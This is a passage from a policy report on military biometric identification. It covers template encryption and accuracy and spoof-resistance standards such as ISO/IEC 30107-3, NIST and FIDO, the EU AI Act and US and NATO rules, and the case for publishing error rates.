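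The rotation R does not reduce accuracy, but a thief who learns it can reverse it. If an enemy captures a handheld that stores R beside the templates, the rotation gives no protection, so R has to stay in secure hardware. Transformations that discard information are harder to reverse, even for someone who knows the secret, but they leave the matcher less information, so it makes more mistakes. Another group of methods locks a random key with the template and uses error correction to release the key when a fresh recording is close enough. These methods suit verification at a gate better than a search, which would have to try every record in turn.

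Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate scores without decrypting the templates. It barely reduces accuracy but takes more time and storage. In 2018 Vishnu Boddeti needed about 0.01 seconds and a 16-kilobyte template for each comparison of two faces. At that speed, searching a list of 500 would take 5 seconds, a full SEEK II watchlist of 40,000 nearly 7 minutes, and the 13 million identities in ABIS about 36 hours. By 2020 Boddeti, Joshua Engelsma and Anil Jain had cut the time for a gallery of 100 million to 500 seconds, partly by compressing the templates. That might be fast enough for a central database. But the key that decrypts the scores must not be on the device that holds the gallery, so a handheld would need a connection to search its own watchlist, which is stored locally for use in places without a connection.

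Unlinkability also conflicts with some of what security forces want. It protects employees by preventing a thief from connecting their gate records with their medical records, but allies share watchlists so that they can match the same person across them. Renewing a wanted person's template also requires keeping the original images, because the person will not come back to enrol again. A thief who gets those images does not need the templates.

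Full encryption with the key in secure hardware is the better first purchase for a handheld because it is cheap and does not affect accuracy. However, the device has to decrypt templates to compare them, so an enemy who captures it unlocked may be able to read them. The army can limit that loss by keeping the images on the central server and loading only the records a patrol needs, for example 500 templates instead of 40,000 full records.

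## Accuracy and attack-resistance limits in technical standards

An army buying handheld biometric devices will want evidence that they recognise people correctly, detect fakes and encrypt their data. Suppliers often respond by citing a standard, but this may prove very little. Some standards set a pass mark, while others explain how to measure errors so that buyers can compare results from different laboratories. ISO/IEC 30107-3 is of the second kind, so a product that accepted most of the fakes in a test can still truthfully be labelled "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3".

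### Standards for measuring

ISO/IEC 19795 is a series of international standards for testing biometric accuracy. It defines error rates and covers how to recruit test subjects, run the test and report the results. Separate parts deal with mobile devices and, since 2024, with differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

The series distinguishes an attempt, which is one try at matching, from a transaction, which can include several attempts before the device accepts or rejects the user. FMR and FNMR describe attempts, and the equivalent rates for transactions are the false accept rate (FAR) and the false reject rate (FRR). A device that has an FMR of 0.01 per cent and an FNMR of 5 per cent, and allows three attempts, has an FAR of about 0.03 per cent. Its FRR could be as low as 0.0125 per cent (0.05^3), though somebody with worn fingertips will probably fail all three times. A supplier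 can make a device look better by quoting FMR alongside FRR.

The number of people in a test limits what it can prove. If software makes no errors in n independent comparisons, the highest true error rate p that is still reasonably compatible with that result satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of 3", and it gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. A test with 25 people provides 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs of strangers, so a perfect result shows only that the false match rate is below about 1 per cent. To show a rate of one in 10,000, the laboratory needs about 245 people, who make 29,890 pairs. (Pairs that share a person are not fully independent, so these numbers are approximate.)

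ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers the testing of PAD. It defines APCER, BPCER and IAPAR, and its 2023 edition adds RIAPAR. Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* explains that this measure combines the acceptance of fakes with the rejection of genuine users. A system like the LivDet entry that stopped fakes only by refusing almost everyone would therefore score badly on it. The standard sets no acceptable level for any of these rates. In comments to NIST, the BIO-iTC (2023), an international group that writes security requirements for biometrics, complained that the previous edition's testing clause mainly defined what to report and gave little information on how to carry out the tests.

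ISO/IEC 19989 fills part of that gap. It gives security evaluators a method for examining a product's accuracy and PAD, including a search for weaknesses that a fixed list of tests would miss. ISO/IEC 19792 sets out general principles for such evaluations but, according to ISO (2025), leaves out non-biometric parts of the system, such as databases and communication channels. An evaluation that covers only the biometric part would therefore not reveal that somebody could delete a watchlist entry or alter a reply on its way to a checkpoint.

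### Standards with a pass mark

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover people who log in to US government services, require a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000 or better for every demographic group at a single fixed threshold. The previous limit was one in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. Showing that a system meets the new limit for each of six groups would take about 245 people per group, or nearly 1,500 in total.

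In the guidelines, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The FMR limit and PAD for faces are requirements. PAD for fingerprints and irises, an FNMR below 5 per cent and an IAPAR below 7 per cent are recommendations. The guidelines forbid voice matching.

NIST also allows biometrics only together with a physical item, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret. It reasons that an FMR does not account for deliberate impersonation, and that faces and fingerprints are not secrets. The limits make little sense without that second item. A system with PAD may allow ten failed attempts in a row before it has to impose a delay. At an IAPAR of 7 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

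1 − (1 − 0.07)^10 ≈ 0.52

That may be tolerable if the attacker must first steal the victim's phone, but an unattended gate that relied on a face alone would lack that protection.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, certifies biometric components for phones and other personal devices. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) define four grades called BioLevels. Accredited laboratories do the tests. The upper end of the 80 per cent confidence interval for each error rate must fall below the limit, so a lucky result from a small test is not enough. The false reject rate (FRR) includes people whom the sensor fails to capture at every attempt, so a manufacturer cannot hide a poor sensor by counting only the usable images.

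Under the FIDO Alliance's requirements, a laboratory testing at BioLevels 1 and 2 checks only that the false accept rate is below 1 per cent, and the manufacturer itself documents the stricter rate of one in 10,000. At BioLevels 1+ and 2+, the laboratory tests the stricter rate with 245 subjects. One paragraph of the requirements instead puts the stricter laboratory limit at BioLevels 2 and 2+. The table of requirements, followed here, is almost certainly right, since the 25 subjects tested at BioLevel 2 cannot demonstrate a rate of one in 10,000. A laboratory may also count up to four fingers of one person as separate subjects, so the 245 subjects may be far fewer than 245 people.

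A second FIDO programme certifies software that compares a selfie with the photograph in an identity document. It is relevant to a base that accepts pass applications by phone.

Common Criteria is an international scheme in which licensed laboratories evaluate the security of products, and member governments recognise each other's certificates. A protection profile lists the requirements for one type of product. For biometrics, the main text is BIO-iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026), which adds requirements to an existing profile for mobile devices. The limits in the table below come from the January 2026 draft of version 2.1. The group has since published that version, according to a conference programme entry, ICCC's *Biometric Security iTC Status Update* (2026). The accuracy limits probably did not change, because BIO-iTC's *Proposed Draft of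 the Biometric iTC PP-Module & Supporting Document* (2026) describes the revision as mainly about attack ratings and higher levels of PAD testing.

| Standard and level | Limit on accepting strangers | Limit on rejecting genuine users | Limit on accepting fakes (IAPAR) | Attack types | Test subjects (accuracy / fakes) | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidelines | FMR 0.01%, every demographic group | FNMR 5%, recommended | 7%, recommended | No number set | No number set | Logging in, with a physical item |
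| FIDO BioLevel 1 | FAR 1% | FRR 7% | 15% | 14 | 25 / 15 | Personal device |
| FIDO BioLevel 1+ | FAR 0.01% | FRR 5% | 15% | 14 | 245 / 15 | Personal device |
| FIDO BioLevel 2 | FAR 1% | FRR 7% | 7% | 14 | 25 / 15 | Personal device |
| FIDO BioLevel 2+ | FAR 0.01% | FRR 5% | 7% | 14 | 245 / 15 | Personal device |
| FIDO remote face check, Level 1 | FAR 1% | FRR 7% | 7% per type, 4% overall | 14 | 25 / 15 | Selfie against an identity document |
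| FIDO remote face check, Level 2 | FAR 0.033% | FRR 7%, or 5% with the digital photograph | 7% per type, 4% overall | 14 | 100 / 15 | Selfie against an identity document |
| Common Criteria module, PAD-L1 | FMR or FAR 0.01% | FNMR or FRR 5% | 15% | Separate test documents | Separate test documents | Unlocking a device |
| Common Criteria module, PAD-L2 or higher | FMR or FAR 0.01% | FNMR or FRR 5% | 7% | Separate test documents | Separate test documents | Unlocking a device |

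Good software can meet far stricter limits than these when the pictures are good. Iris ID's face software, which was far from the best in NIST's test, kept its FNMR near 1 per cent at an FMR a hundred times lower than the strictest in the table. For higher security, BIO-iTC cites ISO/IEC 29156, a guidance standard that suggests FARs of 1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and 0.0001 per cent for basic, medium and high assurance. An army can reasonably ask for the high-assurance rate at an ammunition store.

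The limits on fakes are loose for a different reason, which is that they apply to an average across the people copied. FIDO's laboratories make fakes of 15 people. If a product accepted every fake of one type made from one person and none made from the other 14, its IAPAR for that type would be 6.7 per cent, assuming the same number of tries for each person. It would pass at every level in the table, although one person in 15 would have no protection from that attack.

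A profile from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, BSI (2021), divides its requirements into packages for verification, PAD, administrator logins and the protection of enrolment. This division may be useful to a force concerned about false enrolment records as well as fake fingers, because the phone standards leave enrolment largely to the phone's owner.

### What the levels mean

Both laboratories and standards grade their tests in levels, and "Level 2" has at least three meanings.

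A FIDO product at BioLevel 2 is tested against the same 14 types of attack as one at BioLevel 1, six from the easier category, A, and eight from the harder one, B. BioLevel 2 only lowers the share of fakes that the product may accept, from 15 to 7 per cent.

Presentation attack detection (PAD) is optional in the Common Criteria module, so a product can meet the module's accuracy limits without it. PAD-L1 covers an attacker who follows published instructions, and higher levels cover attackers who use more skill and effort. The draft lists PAD-L3 as an option, but the ICCC programme for September 2026 still described PAD-L3 for faces as planned work.

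Commercial laboratories offer PAD tests at Levels 1 to 3 and often describe them as tests to ISO/IEC 30107-3, although the standard does not define these levels. Broadly, Level 1 covers fakes that an amateur can make in hours from cheap materials, Level 2 adds fakes that take more money and skill, and Level 3 involves specialist work. A buyer should ask the laboratory how much time and money it allowed for each type of fake, and what share of those fakes the product could accept and still pass.

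Security evaluators often score attacks by the effort they require. The European specification for injection attacks, CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, assigns points for the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product that an attack requires. It adds points for access to the product and to the victim's biometric data, and for how closely anyone is watching, to give a total score. David Yambay of the American laboratory iBeta believes that a Level 2 injection test covers attacks that score up to 39 and a Level 3 test covers those up to 49, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post sponsored by iBeta.

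The scores change over time. Suppose an attack that takes an expert two months scores 55. A product can pass at Level 3 even though this attack defeats it. If someone then releases a free tool that lets an amateur carry it out in an afternoon, the score might drop to 30, and the product would fail a new test at Level 2. The old certificate would look the same, so its date matters as much as its level.

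### What a certificate does not show

A certificate covers one version of a product in the configurations the laboratory examined. For FIDO certification, the manufacturer must describe the permitted configurations, such as different thicknesses of glass over a sensor, and the laboratory must consider any protective cover the manufacturer allows. An army that puts a certified phone in a rugged case with its own screen protector, or installs a software update, may be using a combination that nobody has tested.

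The laboratory also tests only some kinds of attack. BIO-iTC's *BIO PAD Toolbox Overview* limits evaluators to artefacts they make themselves and excludes natural characteristics such as a dead person's eye. This rule also appears to exclude a deliberately scarred fingertip and a surgically coloured cornea. Evaluators draw the artefacts from published research and the group's experience, so they do not test an enemy's unpublished methods. As the iris experiments showed, PAD that does well on familiar fakes can miss most fakes of an unfamiliar type.

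IAPAR measures how often impersonation succeeds, so a good result is not evidence that a device resists evasion. ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines a rate for how often a search fails to find a disguised person, but none of the pass marks in the table uses it.

A phone's Common Criteria certificate concerns the software that lets a soldier unlock the phone with a finger or face. It provides no evidence of how well an identification app on that phone, such as Identifi, recognises a driver, because the app uses different software, a different gallery and often a different camera.

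Two rules in the Common Criteria module would have helped with the handhelds that the Chaos Computer Club bought at auction. The module forbids a device to store biometric data in readable form, and it requires the device to process that data in a protected area apart from the main operating system. Both rules are meant for the owner's template, but an army could also apply them to the galleries on its own devices.

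### Injection attacks, deepfakes and morphs

A PAD certificate does not cover injection attacks, in which images bypass the camera. The European standards body CEN approved its specification for injection testing, CEN/TS 18099, in October 2024. It initially applies for three years, and after two years CEN's members must consider whether to turn it into a full European standard. A separate European standard, EN 119 461, already requires injection testing for remote identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

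ISO still listed an international version, ISO/IEC 25456, as a working draft in mid-2026, and iBeta expects publication in 2027. An early draft, ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), requires evaluators to select at least ten types of attack. Evaluators judge these attacks differently from fakes shown to a sensor. An evaluator who gets past the system once has found a vulnerability, and one who can repeat the success has shown that an attacker could exploit it. The result then depends on the attack's score, because attacks that score above the level of the test do not count.

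This is much stricter than an IAPAR of 7 per cent. The stricter limit is justified because an attacker who has learned to inject a file can send it repeatedly, while a fake finger that works on one press may fail on the next. The draft also suggests that a product should not pass if it rejects too many genuine users, and gives 15 per cent as an example. At that rate, a gate used by 10,000 people would turn away 1,500, so an army should set its own limit.

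The CEN specification excludes evaluation of cryptographic features such as secure hardware. An army that relies on signed capture therefore needs a separate examination of how the device protects its signing key. Under the ISO draft, the developer decides whether to publish the evaluator's report. A buyer should insist on reading it, since it lists the attacks the evaluator tried.

ISO has also begun work on *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, a standard that will cover test methods and reporting. ISO/IEC 20059 explains how to measure a recognition system's vulnerability to morphs, including how often a morph matches both of the people in it. Like ISO/IEC 19795, it leaves the acceptable rate to the buyer, so a passport office, for example, has to decide how many genuine applicants it will inconvenience to catch one morph.

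### Image quality and file formats

Two other requirements often appear in American military purchases, and neither sets a limit on matching errors.

The FBI certifies fingerprint scanners for image quality. Its stricter specification, Appendix F, is for scanners whose prints are searched against large databases, while a looser one, PIV-071006, is for one-to-one checks. Both cover resolution, distortion, sharpness, noise and shades of grey. The usual resolution is 500 pixels per inch, or about 20 per millimetre, which puts roughly ten pixels between one ridge and the next.

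Appendix F allows a resolution error of only 1 per cent because larger errors can disrupt matching. If a scanner stretched its images by 5 per cent, two ridge endings 20 millimetres apart would appear 21 millimetres apart. The extra millimetre, about the width of two ridges, is enough to stop a matcher from pairing the two endings with the same points on an older print. Good images improve accuracy, but a well-made false fingertip can also produce an excellent image, and the FBI does not test for fakes under either specification.

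The Electronic Biometric Transmission Specification (EBTS) governs the files that devices send. According to Biometric Update, the Defense Department's version 4.1 extends the FBI's specification and the US national standard for exchanging biometric data, and mainly serves to connect devices to ABIS. It specifies where a file stores fingerprints, faces and irises and how to label each one, so that ABIS can read files from different makers' equipment. A correctly formatted file can still contain a blurred iris image, or a left hand that an operator labelled as the right.

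US Special Operations Command plans to study phone cameras and check the iris images they capture against EBTS 4.1 and ISO standards for image data and quality. It also wants matching scores, because images can satisfy the format and still fail to match.

### Phone limits and watchlist searches

A false non-match rate (FNMR) of 5 per cent is a small nuisance for a phone's owner, who holds the sensor at the right distance, tries again if the match fails, and can type a PIN if it keeps failing. In a watchlist search at a checkpoint, the same rate would let one wanted person in 20 through, even if none wore a disguise. The real share would probably be higher, because people who don't want to be recognised look away, blink and press lightly.

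False matches are an even bigger problem. By the formula for large searches, an FMR of one in 10,000, the strictest limit in the table, would produce a false alarm for about 5 per cent of innocent drivers when each is checked against a list of 500 records. Searching a full SEEK II list of 40,000 would return an average of four strangers per driver, and searching ABIS would return about 1,300. A device that only just met the limit would therefore be useless for all but the shortest watchlists.

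The laboratories could not easily test for a stricter limit either. The next table shows the FMR needed to keep false alarms to 0.3 per cent of searches, and how many people a test with no errors would need to include to demonstrate that rate by the rule of 3.

| Gallery | FMR needed | People needed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 500 records | 1 in 170,000 | 1,000 |
| 40,000 records | 1 in 13 million | 9,000 |
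| 13 million records | 1 in 4.3 billion | 160,000 |

No laboratory will recruit 160,000 people to test a scanner, so evidence for large galleries can come only from tests on big collections of stored images, such as NIST's. Those tests do not include fakes or a particular army's cameras. An army therefore has to combine a certificate for presentation attack detection (PAD) with separate search results, and neither covers an uncooperative person in bad light.

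The limits suit a base gate much better. An employee who shows a card and then a finger roughly matches the case NIST has in mind, a one-to-one comparison backed by a physical item. Even so, an FNMR of 5 per cent would turn away 500 of 10,000 employees at the first try, so a busy base should require a much lower rate. The BIO-iTC module covers the unlocking of a device and leaves more sensitive uses, such as payments and online banking, to a future profile with higher assurance. An army should therefore not treat the module as sufficient for an armoury.

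A new European series, CEN/TS 18212, may eventually help. It separates the general method from "application profiles", which will specify the tests and pass marks for a particular use at a basic, substantial or high level of assurance. CEN's *Personal identification* (2026), the part on evaluation methods, contains procedures for testing accuracy and resistance to attack. The planned parts on fingerprints and faces will add the profiles. Defence ministries could write their own profile for a checkpoint, with a realistically sized gallery and test subjects who try to avoid recognition.

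### Adversarial examples

None of these standards appears to require tests with adversarial examples, which are inputs computed to mislead a model. The new European method has a chapter on products that use machine learning. Its headings cover improvements by the developer and products that keep learning in use, including how often to re-evaluate them, but not adversarial examples.

The existing definitions allow such tests. Wearing patterned glasses is a presentation attack if the wearer intends to interfere with recognition. The ISO draft includes modified samples among the things an attacker can inject, which covers a photograph with computed changes to its pixels. An evaluator could choose either as an attack type to test, but a product can receive a certificate even if the evaluator never considers them.

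Resistance to computed patterns is hard to standardize partly because each pattern works best against the matcher it was computed for, whereas a laboratory can use the same silicone mask on every product it tests. If a standard prescribed a fixed set of patterned glasses, a product could pass simply because it used a different neural network, and an attacker with a copy of that network might still defeat it. A useful standard would have to specify the attacker's resources instead, such as access to a copy of the model or a limit of 10,000 queries, and let the laboratory compute a new attack for each product. That would make the test slower and more expensive, and results from different laboratories would be harder to compare because they would depend partly on the skill of the people computing the attacks.

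## What law and defence policy require

The EU's AI Act, the Pentagon's biometrics directive and NATO's published agreements mainly set out who may use a military biometric device, for what purpose and with whose permission. They leave it to others to decide how many errors the device may make. Whether the AI Act applies depends more on a device's purpose than on who operates it. The Act does not apply to a camera guarding an army base, but it does apply if the police borrow that camera for a city festival.

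### The EU's duty of accuracy

The AI Act, a 2024 law, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems the law classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. The supplier must state the accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use. The system must also resist outsiders who try to change its results. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples.

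Article 15 goes further than the certificates that suppliers usually offer, which do not appear to require any test with adversarial examples. It covers "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", a description that fits a good mask, although it does not name masks or false fingers.

The word "appropriate" sets no numerical threshold. Another article, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires suppliers to test against metrics and thresholds that they chose beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. A supplier therefore can't pick a flattering measure after the test, but it can still set an easy target. If it chose a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1 per cent and met it, the reported figure would be accurate, but the system would still raise 100 false alarms for every 10,000 innocent people. The test data must also represent the people and places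 for which the supplier intends the system, which should help minorities that are scarce in the usual test collections.

Technical standards should eventually make "appropriate" more precise, because a system built to an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. By October 2026 only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

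Delays in writing the technical standards are one reason the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, the rules for biometric systems apply from 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act's ban on most live face recognition by police has applied since 2 February 2025. The amendment also allows users of high-risk systems, not just suppliers, to process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A police force could use that permission to check whether its software flags one ethnic group more often than another.

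### Systems the duty leaves out

The high-risk list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes "remote biometric identification systems" but excludes systems that only verify a claimed identity. "Remote" means the system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance.

In the European Commission's published examples, software that searches for a burglar's face in security camera footage counts as remote biometric identification. A roadside officer who compares a driver's fingerprint with the one stored on the driver's identity card is doing verification. A camera used to find banned fans at a stadium entrance is not remote either, because visitors have to step in front of it to get in.

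By the same reasoning, a gendarme's handheld that searches a watchlist probably does not count as remote identification if the driver presses a finger to the scanner. This is odd because the number of false matches depends on the length of the watchlist, not on whether the driver took part. A force that buys such a handheld may therefore have to demand by contract what Article 15 would otherwise require. Border guards are in a different position because the high-risk list has a separate entry for identifying people in migration and border control.

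The law also excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. A private company that guards a barracks for the army can therefore rely on the exclusion. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, states that a military system used even temporarily for law enforcement or public security comes under the law, and that whoever uses it that way should make sure it complies. A product sold for both military and police use is covered from the start, although the law does not apply when an army uses it for defence.

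A government might try to avoid these requirements by calling a police operation a matter of national security. The word "exclusively" makes that difficult, and the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog points out that the EU's Court of Justice has long interpreted security exceptions strictly.

### An army's face matcher at a festival

An army that uses cameras and face-matching software to watch the perimeter of its bases might lend them to the police for a two-day festival in a city square. The uses the law would permit depend on where the police point the cameras and when they run the search.

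| Police use | Position under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors stop in front of a camera at the entrance | Not remote, so outside the ban and probably not high-risk | – |
| Cameras search the crowd live | Banned, with three exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Police search recorded footage afterwards | High-risk, and usually needs authorisation | 2 December 2027 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out four elements of the ban on live searches: the identification is remote, it happens in real time, the space is publicly accessible, and the purpose is law enforcement. A live search at the festival meets all four. Selling tickets would not change this, because a space can be publicly accessible even if there are conditions for entry. Having soldiers operate the cameras would not change it either, because law enforcement includes work done on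 behalf of the police.

The three exceptions are narrow. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for a suspect in one of the listed serious crimes, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. The country must also have passed a law that allows such searches.

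If an exception applies, the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete everything they collected.

The police may use the live search only to confirm the identity of specifically targeted individuals, so they cannot load the army's whole watchlist, though the Future of Privacy Forum describes an exception for terrorist threats. This limit may improve accuracy more than Article 15 does. If 50,000 people attend and the software has a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, the formula for large searches gives nearly 2,000 false alarms for a list of 40,000 records and about one for a list of 20 suspects.

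Police may not arrest anyone on the software's result alone. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, though national law can waive this requirement for police where it would be disproportionate. Separate confirmation is important, and it was missing in the Mayfield case, where the later FBI examiners knew what the first had concluded.

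For recorded footage, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the police to request authorisation within 48 hours when they search for a particular suspect or convicted person. They need no authorisation to first identify a potential suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence. They must note each search in the police file and report on their use of the system every year. They may not search the footage without a link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

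If the festival takes place before December 2027, the police will need permission for a live search, but the AI Act will not yet require anyone to declare the system's accuracy. The judge can still ask for this information. By law, the judge must decide on objective evidence whether the search is necessary and proportionate, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without knowing how many innocent people the system will flag.

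After that date it may be unclear who has to comply with Article 15. The police appear to be the user under the recital, but they may have neither the software's design documents nor its test results. The army could count as the supplier, because the law's definition includes public authorities that develop a system and put it into service under their own name. An older system might have until 2030 to comply, although it is doubtful whether years of military use count as service under a law that did not apply to that use. The army and the police should settle these points in writing before transferring any equipment. They should also test the system on a crowd, since its results at a perimeter fence may not hold there.

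### The Pentagon's directive and the Army's regulation

The main American policy is Directive 8521.01E, the Department of Defense's *DoD Biometrics* (2016). It encourages collecting biometrics in all military operations where this is legal and appropriate. It puts the Secretary of the Army in charge of the shared systems and the central database, while the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains a watchlist. Everyone who buys biometric equipment has to follow approved standards, but the stated purpose of this requirement is to let systems exchange data, not to limit errors.

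The directive contains no accuracy limit. The closest provision requires the Army to measure the "health and performance" of the department's biometric work and report the results to officials inside the Pentagon. The directive also excludes biometric material collected in a criminal investigation, so it does not cover everything military police do on a base.

Congress ordered a policy update on encryption and disposal. The Pentagon has not published it, and it would not add an accuracy limit. The directive's 2018 amendment assigned oversight to the research and engineering office, but the Department of War's *DoW Biometrics* now lists the under secretary for intelligence and security as responsible.

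The Army long relied on this directive and scattered rules. *Army unveils new Army Biometric Program Directive* (Kohrs, 2022) reports that the Army issued its own first biometrics directive in October 2022. Army Regulation 25-99 followed in July 2026. According to Zavada, it covers everyone from the soldiers who collect the data to the operators who decide whether two records match. Its text is behind a military login, so outsiders cannot tell whether it limits errors or requires tests with fake biometrics. The announcement claims that biometrics "provide certainty of identification", but no published test supports this.

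General rules on military testing fill part of the gap. US law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions, by typical military users. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual, DoDM 5000.101, on operational testing of systems that use AI. Neither sets an error rate for biometrics. Each programme's requirements set the pass mark, and armed forces seldom publish them. When the Pentagon's testers called the match accuracy of US Central Command's regional server lower than acceptable in 2016, readers therefore could not tell by how much.

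### Face recognition by American civilian agencies

Different rules would apply if the festival were held in the United States. Federal law allows the military to lend equipment to the police but generally bars federal troops from enforcing civilian law. Police using the borrowed equipment would follow state and local rules on face recognition, which vary widely. National Guard units under a governor's command have more freedom to help the police, and a Guard unit was the first to receive the Army's NXGBCC kit.

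No federal statute sets an accuracy standard for face recognition by domestic agencies. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, treats one-to-many biometric identification in public places as "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects and monitor them afterwards. They set their own passing scores, their chief AI officers can waive requirements, and the memorandum exempts national security systems.

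The Department of Homeland Security went further in September 2023 with Directive 026-11, which required tests for accuracy and bias and forbade law enforcement action based on a face match alone. The department has since removed the directive from its public website, so its status is unclear. Congress declared in the defence act for 2020 that discriminatory use of face recognition is contrary to American values, but the Congressional Research Service describes that provision as a "sense of Congress", an opinion that creates no duty.

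### NATO and France

STANAG 4715, a NATO standardisation agreement, sets common formats for biometric data, watchlists and reports. STANAG 6515 covers the use of biometrics in operations and intelligence. Each binds only the countries that ratify it. Both deal with sharing and procedure, and neither is publicly known to set an error limit. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to test the reliability of their AI systems throughout the systems' life cycle, but it gives no figures.

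The common format lets a French database read an American file, but it does not show how strict the American threshold for a match was. If an ally reports that a detainee matches a wanted man, it is therefore safer to ask for the recordings and repeat the comparison before acting than to rely on the reported match.

France's Gendarmerie nationale is part of the armed forces but polices much of the country under the interior ministry. The EU's AI Act defines a law enforcement authority by its work, so a gendarme looking for a suspect in a French town is bound by the Act's law enforcement rules, like any police officer. On a military mission abroad, the gendarme can fall under the Act's military exclusion. Soldiers on France's counter-terrorism patrols guard stations and streets but leave identity checks to police and gendarmes.

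French police and gendarmes may use face recognition to search a national file of people involved in criminal cases. In April 2022 the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, rejected a digital rights group's challenge to this practice, partly because nobody could compare a photograph with millions of records by eye. French law allows such searches only where absolutely necessary, but sets no maximum error rate. A 2023 law for the Paris Olympics allowed the use of software to detect dangers in crowds, such as abandoned bags, but explicitly ruled out face recognition.

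| Rule | Demand on accuracy or attacks | Numerical accuracy limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Appropriate" accuracy and resistance to attack, for high-risk systems | None |
| Directive 8521.01E | Approved standards and internal performance reports | None |
| Army Regulation 25-99 | Text not public | Unknown |
| Pentagon testing rules | Realistic field tests | None for biometrics |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Tests before use, set by each agency | None |
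| NATO agreements | Common formats and procedures | None known |
| French rules on the criminal file | Absolute necessity | None |

A single FMR written into law could not suit both a 500-record watchlist and a database of 13 million people, and it would soon be out of date. A law could instead require each force to set its own limits on false alarms and misses for each use before buying a device, and to show that it met them. The AI Act comes closest to this, but it places the duty mainly on suppliers and does not cover purely military systems.

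### Should armies publish their error rates?

The Army has released no error rates, matching thresholds or names of algorithm suppliers for NXGBCC, according to Biometric Update. Some figures probably exist, since the Pentagon's directive requires the Army to measure performance. The directive also requires biometric data to be classified at the lowest appropriate level so that allies and other agencies can use it, but it has no similar rule for performance figures.

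The case for secrecy is that such details help an adversary. An attacker who knows the supplier can buy the same software and practise against it in private. If he also knows the threshold, he can tell when a disguise or computed pattern is good enough. From a list of the fakes that a device misses, he can learn which kinds to try. Even an overall miss rate may help a wanted man decide whether to risk a checkpoint, and a weak system may still deter him if he does not know that it is weak.

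A person flagged by the device can be searched, lose a job on a base, or be detained. Without error rates, a lawyer, a journalist or a civilian court cannot tell whether a match is strong evidence or one of many false alarms. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress ask whether biometric technologies are tested well enough for accuracy and resistance to fakes. Members of Congress can get secret figures that are unavailable to a driver held at a checkpoint.

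These arguments are mostly about different details, so an army doesn't have to accept or reject either of them whole.

| Detail | Value to an attacker | Value to outsiders judging detentions |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate, with the size of the gallery | Low | High |
| Differences in false alarms between groups | Low | High |
| Number of people wrongly stopped or held | Low | High |
| Overall miss rate | Moderate | Moderate |
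| Supplier and software version | High | Moderate, because it leads to independent tests |
| Threshold | High for someone with the same software | Low without error rates |
| Miss rate for each named type of fake | High | Low |

The false alarm rate is the easiest figure to release, because it describes what happens to people who are not on the list. Outsiders could use it to estimate how many innocent people a gate flags each day. An attacker could infer from a very low rate that the threshold is strict, but not how to get past it.

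In 2022 Delhi's police disclosed, in reply to an information request, that they treated a face match with a similarity above 80 per cent as positive. Nobody can work out from that threshold alone how many innocent people the software flags.

British police have published much more without any obvious harm. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the live face recognition used by forces in London and South Wales, and published the threshold, the supplier and the error rates. At the tested threshold the system found 89 per cent of the people it was meant to find, and with a watchlist of 10,000 it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. A suspect who reads these results learns that the system will probably identify him. Armies, however, face foreign intelligence services, which have the money and patience to buy the named software and look for weaknesses. That is a fair reason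 for an army to withhold the supplier's name even if it releases the rest.

An army could follow NIST and publish miss rates for fakes, identifying the less familiar attacks only by number. Or it could confirm only that it tested with fakes and met its own limit.

The EU's AI Act does not guarantee public access to accuracy figures either. Article 15 requires the figures to be given to the system's user, and the annual reports on live searches leave out sensitive operational data.

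The overall miss rate is the detail for which it is hardest to decide whether to publish. Secrecy protects a weak system more than a strong one, but taxpayers and soldiers also most need to know when a system is weak. An army could give the current figure to parliamentary committees and inspectors under the usual secrecy rules, and publish it once a newer version of the software is in use.

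## How a defence organisation should assess a biometric system

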